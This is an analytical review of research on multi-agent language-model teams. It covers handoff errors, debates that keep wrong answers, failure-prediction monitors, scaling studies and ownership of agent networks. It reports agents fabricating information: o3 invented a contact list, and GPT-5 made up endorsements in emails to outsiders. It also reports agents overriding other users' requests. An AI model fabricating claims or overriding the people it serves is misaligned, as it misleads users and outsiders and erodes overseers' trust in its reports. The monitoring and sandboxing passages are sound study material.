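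Later agents corrected many of the planner's errors, and stronger agents corrected more. On AGIEval, 9.1% of final answers were wrong when Claude and Gemini followed a GPT-4o planner, compared with 22.8% when two more copies of GPT-4o followed it.

Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, because Claude had the highest repair rate among executors (10% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Gemini) and GPT-4o had the highest among critics. But one of Claude's three line-ups as executor had the error-prone GPT-4o as planner, and none of Gemini's did, so Gemini had fewer errors to repair. The recommended team was cheaper than three copies of Gemini but never more accurate.

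Barrak also compared these runs with simpler ones that had no structured handoffs. The biggest improvement was on questions about Python programs, where a team of three Claude agents scored 61.4% without structured handoffs and 97.6% with them. The handoffs can't explain much of this gain, because Claude's first answer as planner in the structured runs was already right 96% of the time, before any handoff, whereas Claude answering alone in the baseline test scored 53.5%. Most of the gain must have come from something else that differed between the set-ups, perhaps the wording of the prompts or the way the program read the answers.

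### Debates that keep the wrong answer

Agents that discuss a question as equals have several chances to correct an early mistake but often fail to. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, typically with teams of three, five or seven agents. In most non-coding tasks, the agents first answered separately, then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and revised their own answers for up to five rounds in all.

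The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. It has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. As a check, people described the errors in 200 of the failed runs without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

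Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs and failures of consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is less informative than it looks, since a team that had several rounds and still finished with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
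| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Successful and unsuccessful debates had similar amounts of bad reasoning and differed mostly in what happened after it. Cemri and colleagues likewise distinguish fatal failure modes from ones that a run can survive.

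The size of the gap is uncertain because successful and failed debates were labelled differently. The model that labelled successful debates did not know the outcome, while the labels for failed debates came from a process designed to explain a failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences. The labelling is unlikely to explain all of the sevenfold difference in wrong framing, but the true ratio could be much smaller.

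Their counts of majority opinion don't depend on such labels. Teams kept a correct initial majority in about 91% of debates but corrected a wrong one only about a third of the time.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to override an agent that had been right from the start (17.7% of debates, up from 11.4%). Explicit roles had no detectable effect. A supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the overall failure rate.

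Giving the agents a way to retrieve text did help, reducing failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is unsurprising, but it means that a developer choosing between four more agents and a search tool is better off with the search tool.

Agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to when a team should stop. It rose by 10.5 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points during those that ended in a right one. Even when the answer was wrong, final confidence was about 89%.

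All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small, debating questions with known answers. Pitre and colleagues note that their runs don't cover software teams or long projects in which agents interact mostly through shared files. The laptop team is closer to those settings than to a debate.

### Early warnings

If groups of agents settle on wrong answers in recognisable ways, a program might detect the problem before they finish. Pitre and colleagues trained one on 304 debates to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next. The program uses only patterns in the answers and stated confidence, such as how evenly the group is split and which agents have changed their answers, and not the text of the discussion.

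| Error to predict | Warnings that were right | Errors caught in advance | Accuracy | Accuracy with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Not resolving a disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Not recovering after an agent gives no answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The monitors miss between a quarter and a third of errors, although Pitre and colleagues describe them as having "very high recall", which would mean catching nearly all of them. Much simpler rules, such as warning whenever the agents disagree, do catch nearly all errors, but only because they give a warning in almost every debate.

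The third row shows the most impressive result, but it is also the easiest case, because an agent's failure to answer is a visible sign of trouble. A rule that only checked for missing answers caught 92% of the errors, and 74% of its warnings were right. For unresolved disagreements, the trained program was barely more accurate than never warning.

The labels are uncertain too. A language model labelled when each error began, and two separate runs of the labelling for early agreement matched on only 81% of debates. Pitre and colleagues also measured only prediction. They suggest checking evidence when a warning appears, but did not test whether this would correct the debate.

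A monitor like this could be useful where a false alarm does little harm, such as triggering one extra search. It is not accurate enough for deciding which runs a person can ignore.

### An invented fact under one owner

While agents in AI Village were organising an event, o3 invented a contact list, and the group held on to the error through repeated correction. The Village team, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the false belief to every agent and says it wasted more than eight hours. In the terms used by Pitre and colleagues, the agents agreed too early and then kept a wrong framing after a correction. Nobody checked the claim before others built on it, which is a verification failure in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues.

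Memory makes invented claims harder to remove. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how Village agents often catch a false belief within a session by checking the log of their actions. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. For example, an agent researching laptops might write that a supplier "may offer a discount on 200 units", and two summaries later the analyst agent could be subtracting the discount from the price. Its arithmetic would be correct, and its instructions would give it no reason to check the discount.

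The contact list was one of several such incidents. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* documents invented testimonials, endorsements and engagement figures among Village agents, some of them in emails to outsiders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent seven emails, but GPT-5 made up endorsements while Gemini kept to the truth. Choosing a different model might therefore have reduced the number of fabrications, though seven emails per model is a small sample, and a truthful agent can still repeat what another agent has made up.

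AI Digest operated the whole environment, including agents built on models from several companies, and could have deleted the misleading file, cleared the agents' memories or stopped them. The fabrication still spread, without a hostile outsider, because the agents believed one another. Reid and colleagues devote a chapter of their report to failures that occur when a single organisation governs every agent.

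The owner could clean up afterwards, which is valuable but depends on someone noticing the false record and acting on it. Telling the agents that the list did not exist was a weaker remedy, because it added one more message to contexts that already contained several in favour of the list.

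## When a team outperforms a single agent

Most of the 2023 papers on these frameworks reported that teams beat single agents. AgentVerse reported this for tasks that needed several tools, and MetaGPT for writing software. But a team usually makes more model calls than one agent, so extra computing could account for part of these gains. A team may also see more documents or run more searches, a difference that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think confounds most published comparisons. A fair test needs a single-agent baseline with the same tools and computing budget as the team.

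### The scaling study

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran such a test at Google and MIT in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one control structure and one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two of the six benchmarks they used only eight, because Anthropic had withdrawn an older model.

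They compared five control structures:

- **Single agent.** One agent does all the work.
- **Independent.** Several agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator divides the task, sends the parts to other agents, and checks and combines what comes back, over several rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds to reach a consensus.
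- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and tools throughout. They capped the total number of steps to equalise computation, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. The reasoning budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial.

| Benchmark task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
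|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better than centralised ones on web research (9.2% above the single agent) and office tasks (5.6% above), and almost as well as them on finance. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent at planning, with losses ranging from 39.1% for hybrid teams to 70.0% for independent ones. The average effect of using a team across all six benchmarks was −0.3%, because gains on some tasks nearly offset losses on others.

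The traces show why finance and planning had such different results. In one Minecraft task, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents only added messages.

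In finance, a single agent researching a merger ran its searches one after another and explored none in depth. The team had one agent on regulation and news, one on company filings and one on the effects on operations, all working in parallel, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The laptop purchase involves both types of work. Three researcher agents could check three manufacturers at the same time, since one agent's findings don't change what the others should look for. The comparison, the draft and the review have to happen in order, so dividing them among agents saves no time.

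The team and the single agent had equal budgets in the planning experiment, so each team member had fewer steps than the single agent and used some of them on messages. The experiment shows that a team uses a fixed budget poorly on a sequential task. With a larger budget, the same team might have built the wall.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent already scored above about 45%. They derived this figure from a regression, a formula that they fitted to all 260 results. The part of it that concerns the number of agents is:

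effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent score

The formula uses the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The predicted effect of adding agents is zero when that score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a raw score of about 45%. Above that score, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers performance.

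There is good reason to expect such a threshold. If one agent is right 90% of the time, a team can improve only the remaining 10% of answers and could turn many right answers into wrong ones. But the 45% figure is much less precise than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other number held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it.

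The rule has exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already scored 62.9%. On command-line tasks, where single agents scored only 34.4%, centralised teams did worse. On the two software benchmarks, the rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because one coefficient remains significant when they allow for results from the same benchmark being related. However, that coefficient is for the single-agent score alone, and it shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. The coefficient for the saturation effect itself (−0.236), which indicates that extra agents help less at high single-agent scores, is not significant under this stricter test. Luck may also have contributed to the apparent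 effect, because a single agent that scored high partly by chance will tend to look better than the team it is compared with. A developer can use the threshold as a reason to test one agent first, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Errors in answers and errors in traces

The study contains two measures of how teams multiply errors, and they give very different numbers. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

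error ratio = (1 − team's score) / (1 − single agent's score)

For centralised teams, the two extreme benchmarks give:

- finance: (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57
- planning: (1 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.718 / 0.432 = 1.66

The orchestrated team failed on 43% fewer finance tasks than a single agent, but on 66% more planning tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the ratios were between 1.00 and 1.10. Kim and colleagues put the typical ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

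The trace-level measure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would have an error ratio of only 1.9. The 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents.

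The measure is also hard to interpret for independent agents, which never communicate. Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures among them, yet these agents have by far the highest score for work caused by such failures. Their explanation is that nobody checks an independent agent's mistakes before they reach the final output.

In the regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance (coefficient 0.014, p = 0.66). This does not show that amplification is harmless, because Kim and colleagues assigned each control structure a single value and applied it to every model and benchmark. With only five values, the regression could hardly separate error amplification from the other differences between the structures.

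The scores are better evidence that checking helps. Independent teams scored lowest of the team types on five of the six benchmarks. But the aggregator did not take a vote among their answers, so they were easy to beat.

### The cost of coordination

| Control structure | Turns per task | Messages per turn | Success per token (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 0 | 0.63 |
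| Decentralised | 26.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Kim and colleagues found that a centralised team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent (a 285% overhead) and achieved about a third as much success per token. This is odd in a study with matched budgets. The matching probably covered the agents' reasoning but not all the text they had to read.

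Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of turns T with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A team of six agents would take about 69 turns, and a team of ten about 157. The researchers conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. Their additional tests suggest the limit is less rigid, since teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members.

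The full formula predicts performance only moderately well, accounting for about 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with just the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula identifies the best control structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone. However, it had been fitted to other models' results on the same benchmarks, and it predicts scores on a new kind of task much less reliably.

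The samples are also small on the two software benchmarks, where each configuration had only 20 tasks and the typical margin of error was 20 percentage points either way. The 3.1% loss on software bugs amounts to two or three runs out of 160. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. If the threshold is real, newer models will exceed it on most of these benchmarks, and using a team will help less there.

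### One agent in several roles

Since the agents in a team often share one model, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, asked whether one agent could simply play all the parts. Their method keeps the team's procedure but puts it into a single conversation:

1. Start a conversation that contains the task.
2. Use the team's routing rules to choose the next role, and add that role's prompt to the end of the conversation.
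3. Run the model, carry out any tool call, and add the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the procedure ends.

A single model can provably reproduce the team's behaviour exactly if the tools always return the same result for the same input, the routing depends only on the visible conversation, and the two set-ups share any randomness in the model's output. Both set-ups then send the same text to the same model at each step, so they get the same replies.

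The single conversation can need much less computation because a model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. In a 40-turn group chat with 500-token messages, agents that each start afresh process 390,000 tokens in total. A single agent that reuses its stored calculations processes each message once, for a total of about 20,000 tokens. Separate agents usually can't reuse calculations this way because each agent's text begins with a different role prompt. Putting the role prompt at the end avoids the problem, but the model then receives the text in a slightly different order from the one in the proof.

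Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on coding, maths, question answering, shopping and travel planning, and found that a single agent performed about as well as the teams and cost less. In a pilot, the single agent also matched a team that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They do not claim that one model can replace every mixed team, since another model may contain knowledge that it lacks.

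The single agent still followed the team's steps, so the result does not count against planning before writing or checking afterwards. A separate agent for each step may be unnecessary, however. MetaGPT's test of its roles could not settle this, because removing an agent always removed a step of work as well.

The proof also assumes that every role may read the whole conversation. Waites's Critic is useful because it has never seen the source documents, whereas a single agent playing every role would already have read them. The team's main advantage in the finance tasks was running three searches at the same time, which a single conversation cannot do.

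Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single agent. They rebuilt the designs on shared software, used GPT-4.1 for all of them, and ran each three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding, reading and instruction following.

| Design | Tasks right | Tokens (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
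| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it goes, beat the single agent. About two thirds of its net gain came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The AutoGen design came last, but it used half as many tokens as the single agent, so its score does not show how it would do with the same number. It was also a reconstruction, so Microsoft's own software might give different results.

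ChatEval shows that a team can use four times the resources of a single agent and still do worse. On 371 school maths problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer from ChatEval's maths expert with the team's final answer. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong.

The ranking was different on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns it to other agents, solved 77 of the 165 tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran this test only once. But GAIA's questions require searching and reading files, which makes GAIA closer to what people use agents for than most of the other ten benchmarks. Choosing a design by its overall average would have missed the best one for these questions.

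### Teams with more to spend

OrgAgent, the framework that arranges agents like a company, has some of the largest reported gains from hierarchy. Wang and colleagues report that, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy scored 102.73% higher than a flat team on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. The gain over a single agent was even larger, from 26.6 to 63.1, but the hierarchy used almost eight times as many tokens. Across all their tests, it used roughly 4 to 22 times as many tokens as a single agent.

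There was no single-agent baseline on the same budget, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the organisation. The single-agent scores also look suspiciously low. GPT-5 mini got only 31.3 on SQuAD 2.0, although the test supplies the passage. The scoring rewards overlap with the expected wording, and one of OrgAgent's agents puts the final answer into the format the benchmark requires, so some of the gain may come from formatting. The result is still relevant to developers who already run a flat team, because the hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team in every test.

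*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing teams against groups of agents that worked alone. The teams had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents solved as many tasks as 4k agents working alone.

They also asked four agents to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of the separate attempts and 2,461 for the best human solution. An agent on a team can share a useful trick while the others are still working, whereas agents working separately each have to discover it themselves.

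Park and colleagues also report that separate agents may do better when computing is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. This partly reconciles the studies. Kim and colleagues allowed very little reasoning per trial, so every message used up reasoning that could have gone to the task. By contrast, when progress is measured by a program's size in bytes, every agent can see immediately whether another agent's idea is worth copying.

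### Teams that write formal proofs

The largest agent teams of 2026 translated human-written mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This gave them an exact test of progress, and they also had a great deal of computing power.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two Anthropic projects on Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first, published in September, a researcher and dozens of agents worked for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Agents could query the platform for unproved pieces that were ready, and each piece had its own file, so they did not get in one another's way.

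In the second project, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them and without Prove2Me. The procedure was simple:

1. The developers gave the team 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence outline of the classical proof, and 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved.
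2. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The program reminded it 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.
3. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database.
4. Each agent wrote and tested proofs on its own branch of the code, then submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them.

Separate controls covered the agents' behaviour. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier inspected every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed everything the team had done.

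The run used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first project. At the price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost roughly $80,000, not counting the text that the agents read. This team also had a newer model and the 47 results from September, so the saving is not evidence for the new way of organising the agents.

The run also does not show that 1,000 agents achieve more than one agent with the same budget, since nobody gave one agent two billion tokens. The team's clear advantage was speed. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in up to 28,700 hours of work, which would take one agent more than three years. Kim and colleagues' limit of three or four members does not seem to apply to a team like this one, whose agents coordinated largely through a database and could rely on one another's finished proofs without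 discussing them.

People were more involved in the other large project. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They also reproduce the blueprint they gave the agents at the start, which divides the proof into about a hundred milestones.

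In both projects, Lean checked the proofs, a job that other teams give to a reviewer agent. Unlike a reviewer agent, Lean could not accept a faulty proof, however many agents agreed with it, so a helper's mistake could waste time but could not become part of the result. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem that mathematicians have in mind, so people still had to do that. They also had to deal with gaps in the published mathematics. Axiom found 34 significant departures from the literature that it needed to resolve, and consulted some of the experts whose work the classification depends on.

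Few other jobs have such a check. A program can confirm a laptop's price but cannot prove that the firm has chosen the right laptop, so the laptop team could not rely on such a check to grow to 1,000 agents.

### One owner in every comparison

In every comparison so far, one party ran all the agents. Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams had no orchestrator, but the researchers wrote each agent's prompt, chose its tools, set its share of the budget and designed the debate. The teams' 9.2% gain on web research therefore does not show how well agents from separate companies would work together.

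According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to testing separate interests. They built four settings in which several simulated users had to share something, such as a budget or a group order, and gave the users either an agent each or a single agent for everybody. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, groups with an agent for each user did worse in all four settings. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

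Some remedies helped. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results when the agents shared a budget. For group orders, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than running them again did. The researchers could impose that rule on every user's agent because, even here, all the agents ran in the researchers' own software.

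## The argument that central control requires common ownership

The argument that central control of a team of agents depends on common ownership runs as follows:

1. A framework controls a team through four powers over each agent. Role prompts rely on the power to write its instructions, scheduling on the power to call it, shared memory on the power to read and change its state, and stopping rules on the power to halt it.
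2. A party has these powers because it operates the agent, which means that the agent runs in a program the party can change.
3. In an open network, different parties operate different agents, and no party operates them all.
4. So nobody in an open network holds the four powers over every agent.
5. So nobody can apply the frameworks' mechanisms to an open network unchanged.

Magentic-One illustrates the first two premises. When its orchestrator abandons a plan, it clears the context of every agent on the team. It can do this only because all the agents run in one developer's program.

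The second premise needs a correction, however. A firm may buy an agent from a vendor that runs it on the vendor's own computers. Reid and colleagues do not treat this as an outside agent, because their test is authority over the system, which the firm can have without making every change itself. If the vendor has to edit the role prompt whenever the firm asks, the firm can write the agent's instructions without operating the agent. So the premise should say that a party has these powers if it operates the agent or can direct whoever does. The argument still works, since nobody in an open network can direct every operator, but the corrected premise allows a contract to supply at least some of the powers.

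The conclusion is only that a developer cannot add a stranger's agent to a CrewAI crew, write it a backstory and limit it to 20 steps. This does not rule out the developer's agents doing business with the stranger's.

A much stronger claim is that no central control can cross from one organisation to another. It needs the further premise that contracts, platforms and protocols cannot supply equivalent powers over agents that someone else operates. Whether that is true depends on what counts as equivalent. If the power has to work as an owner's does, immediately and without the other side's consent, a contract can't supply it, because contracts depend on the other party's compliance. But an orchestrator may need only enough power to usually get the work it asked for, on time and in the right form. In that case, the premise is a claim about how well contracts, platforms and protocols work in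 practice, and the numbered argument cannot settle it.

### Who makes the argument

Reid and colleagues come closest to the weak version with their three governance settings, which they call tiers:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Why one party trusts another's agent | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | It knows where every agent came from | That organisation |
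| Federated | Several organisations, under agreed rules | The shared framework vouches for the participants | Each organisation and whoever runs the framework |
| Open | No central authority | It has verified the agent, or it does not trust it | Each organisation, and many acting together |

The risks change along with the controls. In the singular setting, they come from a firm's own agents, such as when one agent's error spreads to the rest. The federated setting adds agents that the firm cannot inspect and whose owners have different incentives. In the open setting, a firm may not know whom it is dealing with. According to Reid and colleagues, controls move further out of the deploying organisation's reach at each step. An open environment can still have some governance if participants voluntarily adopt common standards.

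A firm's choice of where to use its agents determines which setting it is in, however simple the agents are. The laptop firm leaves the singular setting as soon as its researcher agent starts talking to one seller's agent, even though its other agents still deal only with one another.

The Australian government paid for this work, which is partly meant to show policymakers the risks that no existing body can handle. We would therefore expect it to focus on such gaps, but Reid and colleagues also report that firms had hardly begun to connect agents, which does not make the problem look more urgent.

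La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of the frameworks in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They compare current systems with older multi-agent research and find that orchestrators and scripted roles have replaced much of what that field studied. Current systems assume that every agent is a language model that communicates in ordinary language, whereas the older research usually made few assumptions about which agents would enter an environment.

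La Malfa and colleagues also found that only 22 of more than 1,400 articles modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, meaning at their own times. AutoGen, MetaGPT and AgentVerse are among the 22. Asynchrony matters for separately owned agents, which have no common clock or queue of turns. But the researchers' complaint is that the agents lack autonomy and social skill, which could be true of a team inside one firm, so they are not arguing from ownership. Three of the researchers are affiliated with the Institute for Decentralized AI, and one also had support from Microsoft, which develops AutoGen.

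Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, accuse the frameworks of "centralization bias". They list four problems with a central coordinator: if it fails, the whole system fails; it becomes overloaded as agents are added; it reduces the agents' autonomy; and every message must pass through it. Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, which sells an alternative. Agents pay in the company's own digital token, FET, to join its registry. The other two authors, Michael Wooldridge and Emanuele La Malfa, also co-wrote the position paper, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

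All four drawbacks concern control structure and can arise when one firm owns every agent. The paper does not measure them either. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised and decentralised teams took almost the same number of turns, so removing the orchestrator barely reduced the work of coordinating.

Fetch.ai's own design includes a central orchestrator, a language model called ASI:One. In the paper's main example, a user in Cambridge needs a fragile package delivered to London by 5 p.m.:

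1. ASI:One finds an agent that represents a packaging business, gets a quote of 7 FET and asks the user to approve it.
2. It passes the delivery to a logistics agent, which invites couriers' agents to bid.
3. Each courier's agent decides whether to bid and signs its bid with a private key.
4. The logistics agent discards any bid whose signature is invalid, obtains a trust score for each remaining courier and proposes one that charges 25 FET.
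5. The user approves, and a program on a blockchain holds the money until someone confirms delivery.

ASI:One can't rewrite a courier's instructions, make it bid or read its memory, but it still directs the job from request to delivery. Wooldridge and colleagues give this as an illustration and report no trial of it. A valid signature shows only who sent a bid, not whether the courier will arrive on time. Still, the design counts against the strong claim that central control requires common ownership, and it comes from a company with a commercial reason to criticise central control.

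### Owners with different aims

Separate owners usually want different things, and this would cause problems even if they gave each other access to their agents. Suppose a laptop seller let a buyer read its sales agent's memory and pause the agent at any time. The agent would still try to get a high price, because its owner wants one. Conversely, two charities that run separate food banks may have little reason to mislead each other, even if neither has any power over the other's agents.

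If the seller in the laptop purchase would accept $900 per laptop and the firm would pay up to $1,000, both gain from any price in between. But a seller that learned the firm's ceiling could ask for $999, which would cost the firm $19,800 more on 200 laptops than a price of $900. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its limit. Hiding the minimum price is part of a sales agent's job, although a reviewer that hides a figure from its own team has failed.

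Structured handoffs don't remove this difficulty. The seller's agent can fill in every field of a form correctly and still leave out that the model will be cheaper next month. Telling the firm's agent to ask when something is unclear doesn't help either, because it has no sign that anything is missing.

La Malfa and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that cooperation inside a framework will carry over to agents outside it. Most models are trained to respond to users, with little training in dealing with other agents. In most tools, they cooperate because the orchestrator, the workflow or the prompts make them. A developer who connects such an agent to another developer's agent loses the arrangement that made it cooperate inside the framework.

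Some rules can make honesty the most profitable choice without giving anyone an owner's powers. Suppose three sellers would accept no less than $900, $930 and $960 respectively. The firm promises to buy from the lowest bidder but to pay the second-lowest bid. If all three bid honestly, the $900 seller wins and receives $930. Bidding $920 would not earn it more, since its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Bidding $940 would lose it the sale. Each seller therefore does best by bidding its true minimum.

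This works only if the sellers don't collude and the firm reports the second-lowest bid truthfully. Wooldridge and colleagues describe similar results from earlier research on negotiation, including protocols under which an agent could reveal its program code without giving the other side an advantage. The proofs assume that everyone acts rationally and follows the protocol. Good rules can therefore greatly reduce the second difficulty, but they don't settle who enforces them.

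### Decentralised control under one owner

AgentNet is a system with no orchestrator during a run. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, gave every agent a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. A task proceeds as follows:

1. The system scores the abilities that the task needs and gives it to the agent whose own scores match best.
2. That agent's router chooses whether to do the task, forward it, or do part of it and pass on the rest.
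3. Any work it passes on goes to the best match among the other agents.
4. After the task, the system updates the agents' ability scores and the strength of the connections between them.

The update for a connection is:

new strength = α × old strength + (1 − α) × success

The setting α determines how much weight past results carry. Suppose α is 0.8, a connection starts at a strength of 1, and every task sent along it fails, scoring 0. Its strength falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. If the threshold is 0.5, the system removes the connection after the fourth failure. Agents come to rely on partners that have succeeded on past tasks, without anyone assigning them.

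In one run, agents had to pick the phrase with its adjectives in the right order. Without instructions from an orchestrator, three agents in a row forwarded the question, the fourth worked out the rule, and the fifth confirmed the answer.

But Yang and colleagues ran all five. They created the agents, chose the value of α and the threshold, and wrote the program that keeps the scores. That program also selects the first agent and ends a run if a task comes back to an agent that has already handled it. Each router picks from a small, predefined group. AgentNet therefore has decentralised control and a single owner:

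| | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
| **A central orchestrator directs** | CrewAI's hierarchical process, Magentic-One | ASI:One in the package delivery |
| **Peers coordinate** | AutoGen's two-agent chat, AgentNet | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating directly |

The ownership argument is about moving a system to the right in the table, which takes away an owner's powers whether or not an orchestrator remains. Removing the orchestrator moves the system down instead.

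Yang and colleagues present AgentNet as a way for organisations to work together without exposing private data. This is reasonable, because each agent can keep its own memory and no central store has to hold everybody's records. However, they tested the system only with their own agents, on maths, reasoning and using software functions. If sellers ran the agents, somebody would have to keep the ability scores, and every seller would have a reason to inflate its own. An experiment with one owner can't show how the system would handle that.

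AgentNet's results show that a team of agents can manage without an orchestrator. With the model DeepSeek-V3, AgentNet solved 130 of 140 maths problems and MetaGPT solved 129. On 100 reasoning questions, AgentNet answered 94 correctly and MetaGPT 64. Some of AgentNet's success comes from learning from earlier tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 86 on the reasoning questions after a practice phase and 76 without one.

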